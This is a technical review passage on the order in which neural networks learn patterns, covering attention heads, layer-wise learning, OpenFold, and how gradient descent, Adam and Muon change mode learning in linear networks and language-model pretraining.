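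The next stage begins when one head starts to diverge from the others. Its value matrix changes before its attention does, because a softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one position barely responds to small changes in the scores. For a while, the head applies part of a new matrix to the old position, which adds an error. The other heads cancel this error by learning the opposite change in their own value matrices, and the correction fades as the diverging head's attention moves away. Yüksel and colleagues also found these opposing changes in a transformer trained on the original task. Their proof that the diverging head reaches the second most important position assumes that the other heads adapt much faster than it does and that it does not return to the old position.

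The link between importance and covariance is weaker for the original sequences, where each token depends on earlier ones and the inputs are no longer independent. A position with a small matrix may still covary strongly with the next token because it influenced the tokens in between. Yüksel and colleagues ranked the groups by the size of their matrices and left the analysis of correlated inputs for later work.

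### A signal hidden in one token

Another softmax model learns patterns in order of their strength in a covariance, except for one kind. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) used sequences in which every token contains random noise and one also contains a signal. The model has to output that token. The signal mixes a few fixed directions in amounts that change from sequence to sequence. Each head has one trainable vector that determines its scores, and the model averages the heads' outputs without a value matrix.

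When the amounts average to zero, the heads learn the directions from the largest variance to the smallest, and directions of equal variance at the same time. This order is visible in the training data. At each position, Σyx equals the correct output's covariance divided by the number of tokens. With four tokens, high-dimensional inputs and signal variances of 8 and 2, the two signal directions have strengths of (1 + 8)/4 = 2.25 and (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. Every other direction has a strength of 0.25, which comes from the noise.

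The exception is a signal that is always present. In one simulation, the signal contained a constant amount of one direction and an equally large amount of another, whose sign changed at random. Both directions have the same strength in Σyx, but with 10,000 input dimensions, the heads began to learn the constant direction by about time 1 and the changing one only around time 10.

Turning a head slightly towards the constant direction gives more weight to the right token in every sequence, so the slope is nonzero from the start. A similar turn towards the changing direction helps in half the sequences and hurts in the other half, so the slope is zero until the heads begin to differ. The time to learn the changing direction grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, while the time for the constant direction does not grow. In high enough dimensions, a weak constant signal should therefore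 be learned before a strong changing one.

With two directions and four heads, each head tends to learn one of the four combinations of signs, so every head contains both directions, whereas in linear attention the heads divide the directions among themselves. Sagitova and colleagues derived the start of the heads' separation by sign from the curvature of the loss when the mean signal and the starting weights are small. For the later stages, they relied on a heuristic argument and numerical solutions.

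### Attention waits for the output layer

These models learn patterns in a certain order. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) instead studies the order in which layers learn. In its main task, the model decides whether a word of any length contains a certain symbol, and it has to learn which symbol from labelled examples. A single head gives each symbol i a share γᵢ of its attention, and the output layer gives the symbol a weight βᵢ. The model outputs Σᵢ βᵢγᵢ − 1, and the correct answer is 1 or −1.

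During ordinary training of both layers together, the output weight of the target symbol separated from the others before the attention shifted toward the target. In a run with 50 symbols, the target received barely more attention than the other symbols at step 31 and nearly all of it by step 127.

The reason is visible in the slope. If the score of symbol i rises slightly, the answer changes at the rate

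γᵢ(βᵢ − β̄), where β̄ is the average output weight, weighted by attention.

If all the output weights are equal, this is zero for every symbol in every word, because moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the output. Attention therefore gets no training signal about the target symbol until the output weights differ, however strongly that symbol predicts the answer.

In the two-weight network, both weights start near zero, and each grows slowly while the other is small. Here attention starts as an even average over the word, so the output layer can begin learning before attention changes. The other models have a similar asymmetry. In the simplified task of Yüksel and colleagues, the value matrices grow first, and the pull on position k then increases in proportion to the squared size of A_k. In the diagonal transformers of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, the steepness g is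 zero for every key-query pair while the head's value-output product is zero, so a key-query pair cannot be the first to become active. Strength can still rank the patterns, but only after this delay in attention learning.

For the symbol task, a covariance computed before training identifies the right symbol. If all weights start at zero, the first step on the output layer moves each βᵢ in proportion to the average of (correct answer + 1) × (the symbol's share of the word). With 50 symbols, this average is 0.04 for the target and about 0.02 for every other symbol. But the task has only one pattern to learn, so it cannot test whether stronger patterns are learned first.

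Han and Ghoshdastidar tested whether the delay is necessary by training the layers separately. They proved that one gradient step on evenly spread attention, followed by any amount of training of the output layer, fails for at least one target symbol. Training succeeds for every target when it takes one step on the output layer, then one on attention, and then trains the output layer further. The table gives the average test accuracy of these schedules on five tasks, starting from random weights.

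| Task | Both layers together | Output layer only | Attention step first | Output step first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word contains one target symbol | 100% | 86% | 76% | 100% |
| contains at least one of two | 100% | 85% | 75% | 100% |
| contains both of two | 99% | 75% | 91% | 93% |
| first and last letters agree ("even pairs") | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| recall which token followed the current one earlier | 100% | 16% | 26% | 100% |

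In a sixth task, the model had to find the one informative token in a sequence and compute a number from it. The error was 0.01 when both layers were trained together, 0.01 when the output step came first, and 0.43 when the attention step came first.

The output layer also moved first on the other tasks when both layers trained together, but on even pairs its lead was very short. Attention then grew as fast as the output layer and reached its final state first. Like the product of two inputs, even pairs has no useful covariance with single letters. In words of two or more letters, each letter is equally likely to be a or b whether the answer is yes or no. Importance computed from individual letters would therefore be zero, although the trained model classifies every word correctly.

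The task with two required symbols is a different kind of exception. The output layer still learned first during joint training, but training attention alone reached 94%, slightly better than taking the output step first. The model for this task has four heads because one head cannot express the solution. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that, with several heads and random output weights, some heads favour a target symbol from the start, so their attention has a useful gradient immediately. The delay may therefore matter less in wider models. They do not determine how many heads would be enough to train attention first.

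### Proteins that unfold one dimension at a time

OpenFold, an openly available version of the protein model AlphaFold2, uses transformer-based layers to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence and related sequences. This is a practical task with a known correct answer. Jänes and Beltrao (2024), in *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, recount that the OpenFold team examined the model during training and found that separate runs tended to pass through similar phases, in which the predicted structures were first one-dimensional, then two-dimensional and then three-dimensional.

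Biderman and colleagues add that the early predictions are close to the best lower-dimensional projections of the final ones. Suppose the positions of a protein's atoms have variances of 6, 3 and 1 along its three principal axes. The best one-dimensional projection keeps the longest axis, which accounts for 60% of the total variance, and the best two-dimensional projection keeps 90%. A deep linear network with whitened inputs also passes through the best fits of rank one, two and three.

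The resemblance does not show that the cause is the same. A mode describes the whole data set, while each protein has its own principal axes. Proteins also have arbitrary orientations in their data files, so averaging the coordinates over many proteins would not give a meaningful covariance with the sequence. Any method that reduces large position errors first might begin with the longest axis. Biderman and colleagues list as an open problem whether existing theories of simplicity fit these observations and could have predicted them.

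Jänes and Beltrao report that OpenFold also learned finer details late. It fully learned secondary structure, such as the helices and sheets found in most proteins, only after the overall backbone had become reasonably accurate. Frequency alone doesn't easily explain this order, because these local shapes are very common and can be predicted from the sequence alone. The order is consistent with the model first learning the patterns that contribute most to the error, since a misplaced helix can move many atoms a long way, while a badly formed one moves them only slightly. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure each pattern's contribution before training and compare it with when the model learns that pattern.

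## Changing the optimizer: gradient descent, Adam and Muon

In a deep linear network, the strongest mode grows first because its part of the gradient is largest. Gradient descent keeps these differences when it updates the weights, but the optimizers that developers use for large models remove much of them. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the step of each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4, rescales whole directions of a weight matrix. The rule that stronger modes come first is therefore partly a property of gradient descent, and under the simplest form of Muon the weaker modes finish first.

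### Muon's update

The gradient of a weight matrix is a matrix, so it has a singular value decomposition. Muon keeps the singular directions and sets every nonzero singular value to one. For the data set with two examples and a model with a single weight matrix that starts at zero, the direction of steepest descent is Σyx = [2 1; 1 2], whose modes have strengths 3 and 1. Gradient descent moves three times as far along the strong mode as along the weak one. Muon replaces the 3 with a 1, which turns the matrix into the identity, [1 0; 0 1], so it moves equally far along both modes.

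In practice, Muon applies this operation to momentum, a running average of recent gradients. It approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, because an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow. Theorists usually study a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and no momentum.

### Equal growth

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, showed that spectral gradient descent learns all modes of a linear network at the same rate. The two-layer case needs only a small change to the earlier equations. With whitened inputs and aligned weights, gradient flow gives da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab) for each mode. Apart from their signs, the right-hand sides are the singular values of the two gradient matrices. Muon sets their sizes to one and leaves only the signs:

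da/dt = sign(s − ab)

db/dt = sign(s − ab)

If both weights equal √θ, the learned strength θ = ab changes at the rate 2√θ · sign(s − θ). The same change in the unit of time as before absorbs the 2:

dθ/dt = √θ · sign(s − θ).

According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026), √θ grows at the constant rate ½ from a start near zero, so every mode follows θ = t²/4 until it reaches its strength s at t = 2√s. For example, a mode of strength 1 finishes at time 2, and a mode of strength 4 finishes at time 4.

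| Mode strength | Share learned at t = 1 | at t = 2 | at t = 2.83 | at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All unfinished modes have the same learned strength at any moment, and the weak ones finish first because they have less far to go.

These times are not comparable with those for gradient descent, so the halfway time of 2.07 for the mode of strength 4 under gradient descent doesn't show that gradient descent is faster than Muon. Doubling all the outputs in the data doubles every mode strength, which roughly halves the times under gradient descent but multiplies those under Muon by 1.41. Only the order of the modes and the ratios between their times are meaningful when comparing the two optimizers.

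Under Muon, small starting weights no longer separate the stages, because Muon takes a full-size step however small the gradient is and so doesn't slow down near a saddle. A mode of strength s finishes at time 2(√s − √θ0), so reducing θ0 from 0.001 to 0.000001 only moves the finishing time of a mode of strength 1 from 1.94 to 1.998. On the two-example data set, gradient descent pauses near a loss of 1, but Muon finishes the weak mode first, when both learned strengths are 1 and the loss is 4. The network's function has rank two from the start under Muon, so its rank doesn't rise in stages.

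In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) reached the same conclusions through scaling arguments and simulations. They also took advantage of the absence of saddles in a problem with 25 modes and starting weights of size 0.0001, where one tiny step aligned the two layers and one very large step then raised every mode to about half the strength of the strongest. With fixed-size steps, a finished mode keeps overshooting its target in both directions at the end of training, so they halved the step size at every step to make the weights converge.

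### Where strength and frequency still matter

Full-batch Muon, which computes each gradient from all the training data, removes the effect of frequency on how quickly the network learns separate associations. An item's probability p multiplies its whole gradient, so p has no effect once Muon sets the gradient's singular value to one. Each item finishes at time 2√‖y‖, whatever its p. The item with p = 0.2 and ‖y‖ = 1 finishes at 2, and the item with p = 0.1 and ‖y‖ = 3 finishes at 3.46. Gradient descent learns them in the opposite order. With random batches, a rare item still has to appear in a batch before the network can learn it.

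Vasudeva and colleagues found that Muon has a related benefit for rare classes in practical image classifiers. They trained ResNets on small photographs, with 20 times as many examples of some classes as of others. Muon and two optimizers that do not equalise singular values reached similar accuracy on the common classes, but Muon was more accurate on the rare ones, especially early in training.

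Extra depth spreads the modes' learning times further apart under gradient descent but brings them closer together under full-batch Muon. With L weight matrices, each factor of a mode of strength s only has to grow to s^(1/L). With one matrix, a mode of strength 4 therefore takes four times as long to learn as a mode of strength 1. It takes twice as long with two matrices and 1.6 times as long with three.

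The finishing time depends on how large the weights must become, so the weak modes do not always finish first. In linear attention, Dragutinović and colleagues show that the time to learn a component with input variance λ is proportional to λ^(−1/3) for long prompts. Components with a large variance finish first because they need smaller weights. This is the same order as under gradient descent, but the gap is much narrower. For λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the times differ by a factor of 1.6, compared with 16 for gradient descent from equal starting weights.

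Strength also determines which modes a narrow network learns. The gradient of a single hidden neuron's weights is a vector with only one singular value, so Muon changes its length but not its direction. Rhee and colleagues analysed such a neuron with two modes and equal starting weights along both. If one mode is twice as strong as the other, the weaker mode accounts for only 0.1% of the squared length of the neuron's weight vector by the time the weight along the stronger mode has grown a thousandfold. If the stronger mode is only 1.1 times as strong, the weaker mode still accounts for 22% at that point.

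### Adam and rare words

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, only the sign of the gradient is left, and every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Theorists use this simpler method, sign descent, as a model of Adam.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, traced part of Adam's advantage to rare words. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the words to be predicted into groups by frequency, each covering about a tenth of the text. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the groups of rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

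They reproduced the gap between gradient descent and Adam with images. They started with ten classes of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 examples each, and added about 10,000 classes with five examples each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode. The rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, but Adam learned both halves. Every step used the full dataset, so the difference can't be explained by rare classes seldom appearing in random batches.

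For a linear classifier with one distinct one-hot input per class, Kunstner and colleagues proved that under gradient flow the loss on a class falls as 1/(pt), where p is the frequency of the class and t is training time. A class that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as long to reach the same small loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially and at the same rate for every class. Adam's progress depends less on frequency than gradient descent's does, which is probably part of the reason Liu, Liu and colleagues measured only a short delay for a rare task.

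Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that sign descent benefits from the one-hot inputs, because each class then has its own weights. In general, Adam's effect on the modes depends on the coordinates. The sign function turns the matrix [2 1; 1 2] into [1 1; 1 1], which contains only the strong mode. A single weight matrix trained by sign descent from zero would bring the strong mode to two thirds of its final strength before the weak mode began, and both would finish together. If the same modes lie along the coordinate axes, the matrix is [3 0; 0 1] and sign descent gives the identity, as Muon does. Both modes then grow at the same rate, and the weak one finishes first. Dragutinović and colleagues note that Adam can also push the weights out of alignment with the modes, so there is no general formula for its learning order.

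### A predictive pixel

When several features predict the answer, the optimizer affects which of them a network uses. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer ReLU networks on data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. A straight boundary separates the classes fairly well, and a bent one does slightly better. Assuming unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, they proved that gradient flow finds a straight boundary and sign descent finds a bent one.

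They then trained networks to distinguish images of the digit 0, which had a red patch in the corner, from images of 1 and 2, which had a green patch. When they swapped the colours at test time, the network trained with Adam classified 86% of the images correctly, compared with 67% for the one trained with stochastic gradient descent. Adam also did better (98% against 90%) on artificial data in which a single bit usually matches the correct answer but a function of eight other bits always determines it. These results suggest that gradient descent's preference for simple features makes it more vulnerable than Adam to misleading ones, though they note that richer features are not always preferable.

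Dragutinović and colleagues found that either optimizer can have the advantage. They added one bright pixel to each training image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so the network could classify every training image from the digit's shape or from the pixel alone. To see which it used, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images whose pixel indicated a different digit.

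With the pixel at its standard intensity, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer and still mainly followed it at the end of training. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and ended up relying on it more. Adam also did worse than stochastic gradient descent. Both features could be read from the last hidden layer throughout training with either Muon or stochastic gradient descent, so the networks differed in how strongly they used each feature.

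Stochastic gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel at low pixel intensities, but Muon did better at high intensities. The linear theory can explain this reversal. A brighter pixel has a larger covariance with the answer, so beyond some intensity it becomes the strongest pattern and gradient descent learns it first. Muon learns both patterns together, which helps when the pixel is the stronger pattern but hurts when it is the weaker one. This also fits an experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues with coloured digits, where colour dominated the strongest directions of the images and Muon did better on digits with an unusual colour.

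The comparison uses the best accuracy reached during training, so knowing when to stop requires test images without the pixel. The match is also qualitative, because Dragutinović and colleagues assumed curves for the strength of the two features instead of measuring mode strengths in the network.

### Learning what tasks share

In the linear theory, properties that many items share form stronger modes. Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether a network still finds shared structure without this advantage. Their linear network has seven input sources and seven output destinations, each with its own layer, and one shared hidden layer. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network must map each number to a fixed vector. Training covers only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

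After training with stochastic gradient descent, the network answered all 49 combinations correctly. With spectral gradient descent, it learned the 14 training combinations equally well but failed on most of the others. Stochastic gradient descent produced a hidden weight matrix with a rank of about four, as many as there are numbers, while spectral gradient descent produced one with a much higher rank. Under gradient descent, a representation that serves many combinations receives a gradient from each of them, so it grows faster than one that serves a single combination. Spectral gradient descent removes this difference in speed, so the network can memorise the combinations separately.

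A small transformer with two softmax attention layers of two heads each showed a similar difference. It had to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. For example, a step of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2 and so on. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. With stochastic gradient descent, the model still learned to continue sequences with a step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2, but with Muon or Adam it did not.

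However, stochastic gradient descent lost its advantage when Dragutinović and colleagues made the model more like a practical language model. It failed on the unseen step after any one of these changes: switching from squared error to cross-entropy, adding layer normalization, or adding the usual feedforward layers. Reducing the size of the heads had the same effect. The routing task is therefore better evidence that equal growth can prevent generalisation, and the transformer experiment provides little evidence about language models.

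### Small batches restore part of the order

The equal-growth result assumes that Muon uses the exact gradient. In practice, each batch gives a noisy estimate, and Jacobs and Burkholz argue that this noise restores the faster growth of strong modes. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 along one mode and 0.2 along another, and each estimate has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is positive slightly more often than negative, so its sign averages 0.08 for the first mode and 0.16 for the second. With a standard deviation of 0.01, both averages would be almost 1. Noise smooths the jump in the sign function into a gradual slope, so when the noise is large, the average step is roughly proportional to the gradient.

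For a two-layer linear network with very noisy gradients, the equation becomes

dθ/dt = √θ · (s − θ).

Stronger modes are again faster, but the modes overlap much more than under gradient descent. With θ0 = 0.001, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach their halfway points at 0.87, 1.21 and 1.70. When the strongest is half learned, the network has already learned 19% of the weakest, compared with 0.8% under gradient descent. (The time in this equation also runs faster relative to the number of training steps as the loss falls, which brings the later modes even closer together.)

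When Muon's gradients are noisy enough, greater depth widens the gaps between modes. With L weight matrices, the factor √θ becomes θ^(1 − 1/L), which approaches θ as L grows, so a very deep linear network trained with noisy Muon should behave like a two-layer network trained with gradient descent. When the gradients are exact, depth narrows the gaps instead.

The derivation assumes that the noise is independent for each mode, averages to zero and has a variance proportional to the loss, so it fades as the network learns. These are strong assumptions. Independence leaves out any mixing between modes, and real batch noise is usually concentrated in a few directions. Any symmetric distribution that is smooth and has positive density near zero gives the same approximation as normal noise, even if its variance is infinite, because the sign function is bounded and so limits the effect of extreme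 values.

In simulations of a two-layer linear network with five modes, Muon learned all the modes at the same time when trained on full batches, but clearly one after another when each batch contained a single example. The separation was sharper than the equation predicts, and Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that the structure of real batch noise may be the reason. The separation persisted when they added momentum.

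They also trained larger models with different batch sizes and measured the effective rank of the weights, which is high when a matrix has many singular values of similar size. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate. The effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest.

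The change was much smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters. Its total effective rank rose by 0.6% when the batch size quadrupled at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.3% when the learning rate increased in proportion to the batch size. The differences were consistent across three random seeds. Because the amount of data stayed the same, larger batches also meant fewer training steps, so batch noise may not be the only cause. The rank at the end of training also doesn't measure the order in which the model learned its patterns.

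Batch noise does not always restore the advantages of gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues used random batches in the pixel, routing and transformer experiments, and the optimizers still produced different solutions, even with only 14 examples per batch in the routing task. Jacobs and Burkholz do not test these tasks, so it is unclear whether even noisier gradients would help a network trained with Muon find the shared structure.

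### Consequences for language models

The gradient descent formula doesn't apply directly to language models, because developers train them with Adam or Muon. With these optimizers, rare words should be less delayed than the formula implies, and a strong pattern should have a smaller head start over a weak one. How much smaller depends on the batch size, the depth of the network and, for Adam, how the patterns are spread over individual weights. Training a large model with plain gradient descent for comparison is difficult because, as Dragutinović and colleagues point out, such runs tend to become unstable.

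A language model could learn strong patterns before weak ones without following the two-layer equation. Noisy Muon also produces this order, and so might a dependence of weak patterns on strong ones. Measuring how learning time varies with strength would be more informative. In a two-layer linear network, a mode one-tenth as strong as another takes up to ten times as long to learn under gradient descent, at most about three times as long under very noisy Muon, and a third as long under full-batch Muon.

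## Language model pretraining: how far the prediction reaches

Before training a two-layer linear network, researchers can predict its learning order from a single matrix, the covariance between its inputs and outputs. To test the same prediction on a language model, they would have to describe its training text as inputs and outputs, compute the covariance between them, and check whether the model learns the strongest modes first. The output is the next token, but the input is all the text before it, and there is no obvious way to turn that text into a fixed-length list of numbers.

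### Why the covariance is hard to define

One option is to give every context its own one-hot input, much as the next-token theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis does. Almost every long context occurs only once. If all N contexts in the training text are different, each mode pairs one next token with all the contexts it follows, and a token that occurs m times has a mode strength of √m/N. A token 100 times as common as another therefore has a mode ten times as strong. A network trained on such inputs would learn tokens from most to least frequent, and nothing it learned would apply to a new context.

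Shorter contexts repeat more often, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, note that the number of distinct contexts grows exponentially with their length, so counting them reliably would require an impossible amount of text. *Context Staircase* (2026) instead describes each token by the tokens that occur around it, first singly, then in pairs and larger groups. Each level contains the levels below it. The theory still lacks a rule for how many levels to use.

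Another option is to use the model's own hidden states as inputs. They summarise contexts in a way that lets the model apply what it learns from one context to similar ones. But hidden states change throughout training, so their covariance with next tokens changes too, and researchers can't compute it in advance.

The output matrix, which turns hidden states into scores for each token, also changes during training, so it is harder to tell when a model has learned something. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B scores "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues combined the same hidden state with the output matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher. They found that Pythia's output matrix reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned, the gap between what the hidden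 states encoded and what the outputs reflected closed sooner when the matrix learned faster. If a model's answers are used to date what it learns early in training, the dates may therefore depend more on the output matrix than on the rest of the network.

### Covariance between distant tokens

Cagnetta and colleagues measured a simpler covariance that doesn't depend on any model. For each pair of tokens, they took the probability that the second comes n positions after the first and subtracted the product of the two tokens' probabilities. This gives one matrix for each distance n, and the matrix's largest singular value is the strength of its strongest mode. In TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, this strength falls roughly as n^(−0.88). In Wikipedia articles, it falls as n^(−0.94) over about the first 32 positions.

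They used these strengths to predict how much text a model needs, rather than how long it has to train. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces covariances of about 1/√P. A model can use tokens at distance n only if the sample is large enough for the real covariance at that distance to exceed this noise. With the exponent for TinyStories, doubling the distance requires about 3.4 times as much text.

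This result, combined with the rate at which longer contexts reduce uncertainty about the next token, gives a formula for the loss with no constants fitted to the loss curves. As the amount of text P grows, the part of the loss that training can remove should fall as P^(−0.185) on TinyStories and P^(−0.141) on Wikipedia. Cagnetta and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each amount of text, and the measured losses were consistent with both predictions. The tests cover useful contexts of up to a few tens of tokens.

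This is good evidence that a covariance in the text limits what a language model can learn, but it doesn't show that the covariance sets the speed of learning. Under the two-layer formula, doubling the distance would multiply the learning time by only about 1.8. Both accounts predict that models use nearby tokens before distant ones. They are hard to separate in ordinary pretraining because text is rarely repeated, so the number of steps and the amount of text grow together. A model may learn a pattern late because the pattern grows slowly in the network or because the model has not yet seen enough text to distinguish it from chance.

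### From single words to longer sequences

Language models learn short sequences of words before longer ones. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A unigram model uses only how common each word is, a bigram model also uses the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two.

In an earlier paper, *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found a similar progression in image classifiers. They trained a network on small photographs and copies of it on artificial images. One artificial set matched the photographs only in the mean and covariance of each class. For about the first 50 steps, the copy trained on this set classified real photographs as accurately as the original network. A copy trained on much more realistic images matched the original's accuracy for about 2,000 steps. The network therefore seems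 to rely on means and covariances at first and on more complicated statistics later.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They proved that if each token is a one-hot vector, n-gram frequencies are the moments of the data, which are averages of products of its entries. Unigram frequencies are means, and bigram frequencies are the averages used to compute a covariance matrix. They then tested Pythia models on random text with the same unigram or bigram frequencies as the training data. The loss reached its low point earlier on the unigram text than on the bigram text, then rose on both until about step 1,000 and fell again. They attribute the second fall to the models learning to estimate a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

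*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the study compared the probabilities the model gave to words in new sentences with the predictions of n-gram models of length one to five. The match with unigrams peaked first, followed by bigrams and then longer n-grams. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in larger models.

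The same stages appeared in Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers. Michaelov and colleagues trained models of all three architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities from any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher. This agreement suggests the order of learning comes largely from the text and the prediction task, as the covariance theory requires.

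However, these experiments rank statistics by length, not strength. The unigram stage needs no covariance, because a model can reach it by learning one number for each word. The covariance theory makes a separate prediction for each of the huge number of patterns in the bigram stage. The theory also allows a model to learn a common three-word phrase, such as "one of the", before a rare word pair. An average over tens of thousands of words can't show whether this happens. The effects of length and frequency are also hard to separate in these experiments.

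*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing co-occurrence directly. It uses child-directed speech with separate tokens for things in the environment and for the words that name them. At each checkpoint, it compares how often the two tokens occurred near each other with how much the environment token helped the model predict the word. In transformers and Mamba-2, co-occurrence explained early learning, but later improvements diverged from it. In an LSTM, an older type of network, co-occurrence increasingly explained the differences between words, but the model improved little. Raw co-occurrence differs from covariance, though, because two common words often appear together by chance.

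### How many steps can look like a smooth curve

The total loss of a language model falls smoothly, while the loss on a single token typically falls in one quick drop. The linear theory can reproduce both patterns. Suppose a network has whitened inputs and very many modes, where mode k has strength 1/k. The network learns mode k at a time roughly proportional to k, and learning it lowers the loss by 1/k².

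| Modes learned | Loss that remains | Share of the loss that the latest mode removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | – |
| 1 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1% |

The steps become harder to see as training continues, from an obvious first step to an almost invisible hundredth. Later modes also overlap, because neighboring modes such as 100 and 101 have nearly the same strength. After the network has learned k modes, the remaining loss is about 1/k. Since k is roughly proportional to the training time t, the loss falls as 1/t. More generally, if the strengths fall as k^(−a), with a greater than ½, the loss falls as t^(−(2 − 1/a)), apart from logarithmic factors.

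Wang and colleagues found this composition in real training curves. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a test set. The midpoints of these curves followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. From these midpoints and a single average shape for the drop, they could reconstruct the rate at which the total loss fell. On an artificial arithmetic task with equal numbers of examples at ten levels of difficulty, the total loss fell almost in a straight line.

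The smooth curve does not show what sets the learning times, because skills with power-law frequencies, as in the model of Michaud and colleagues, would also produce one. Wang and colleagues found that drops came earlier for common tokens than for rare ones, and later for tokens that needed a longer context. This delay kept increasing for contexts longer than 256 tokens. These measurements confirm that frequency and context length matter, but Wang and colleagues did not compute the covariance behind any token's drop.

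The shape of the drops is a more specific test, and it counts against the two-layer formula. In that formula, the main rise of a mode of strength s takes about 4.4/s, so a mode with a tenth of the strength should come later and rise ten times as slowly. Wang and colleagues shifted early and late drops in time to line them up, without stretching them, and found very similar shapes.

An intervention on the arithmetic task supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues increased the share of training data made up of examples the model was due to learn next by 10 percentage points, and the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. The formula predicts that the loss on more frequent examples should drop earlier and more steeply. The individual drops did come earlier, but they did not become consistently steeper. Adam may explain some of the mismatch. Another possible reason is that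 a token's loss drops only when the model has learned the last of several necessary patterns.

### Common and rare words

A language model's embeddings show the effect of frequency more directly. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. For each group, they compared the distances between the words' embeddings at every checkpoint with those at the end of training.

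The most common words settled into their final arrangement first. But when Papadimitriou and Prince plotted the same data against the expected number of times the model had seen each group of words, rarer words needed fewer occurrences to settle than common ones.

This result doesn't fit the simplest version of the linear theory. For separate associations of equal size, frequency only affects how fast each one is learned over time, so common and rare words should follow the same curve when plotted against the number of times each word has occurred. The difference may arise because rarer words benefit from what the model has already learned about similar words. The optimizer may also contribute.

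The measure may also make rare words seem to settle quickly. It compares each group with its own final arrangement, so a group that hardly moves is close to it from the start. Papadimitriou and Prince found that every group except the 100 most common words still partly resembled its random starting arrangement at the end of training. This would not happen if training had started from vanishingly small weights.

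It is also unclear whether frequency is the cause. Grammatical words such as "the" and "of" settled earlier than words with more specific meanings, but they are also more common, and Papadimitriou and Prince could not separate the effect of frequency from that of word type. The arrangement of the embeddings matched human judgements of similarity within about 10,000 steps. After step 20,000, the words that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The words in each such pair are strongly associated because they share a meaning, but both are rare, so their late movement is consistent with both frequency and unweighted covariance as explanations.

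### Shortcuts before the correct method

To find out whether frequency causes a learning stage, researchers have to change the frequency. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the language model's answers from how often each name had appeared in the training text so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. They then removed each of these three predictors in turn to see how much it contributed to the predictions.

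They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with correct comparisons, which made up at most 1% of the data. The models first chose the more common name. This phase peaked at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000 regardless of the number of comparisons, but the models' later behavior depended on that number.

| Share of comparisons in the data | After the frequency phase |
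|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | a lasting preference for one position in the question |
| 0.1% | a shorter position phase, then the correct method from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | the correct method within the first 1,000 steps, with no position phase |

When Chan and colleagues selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the correct method sooner. This shows that word frequencies contribute to the first phase, although the selection also changed the text's topics.

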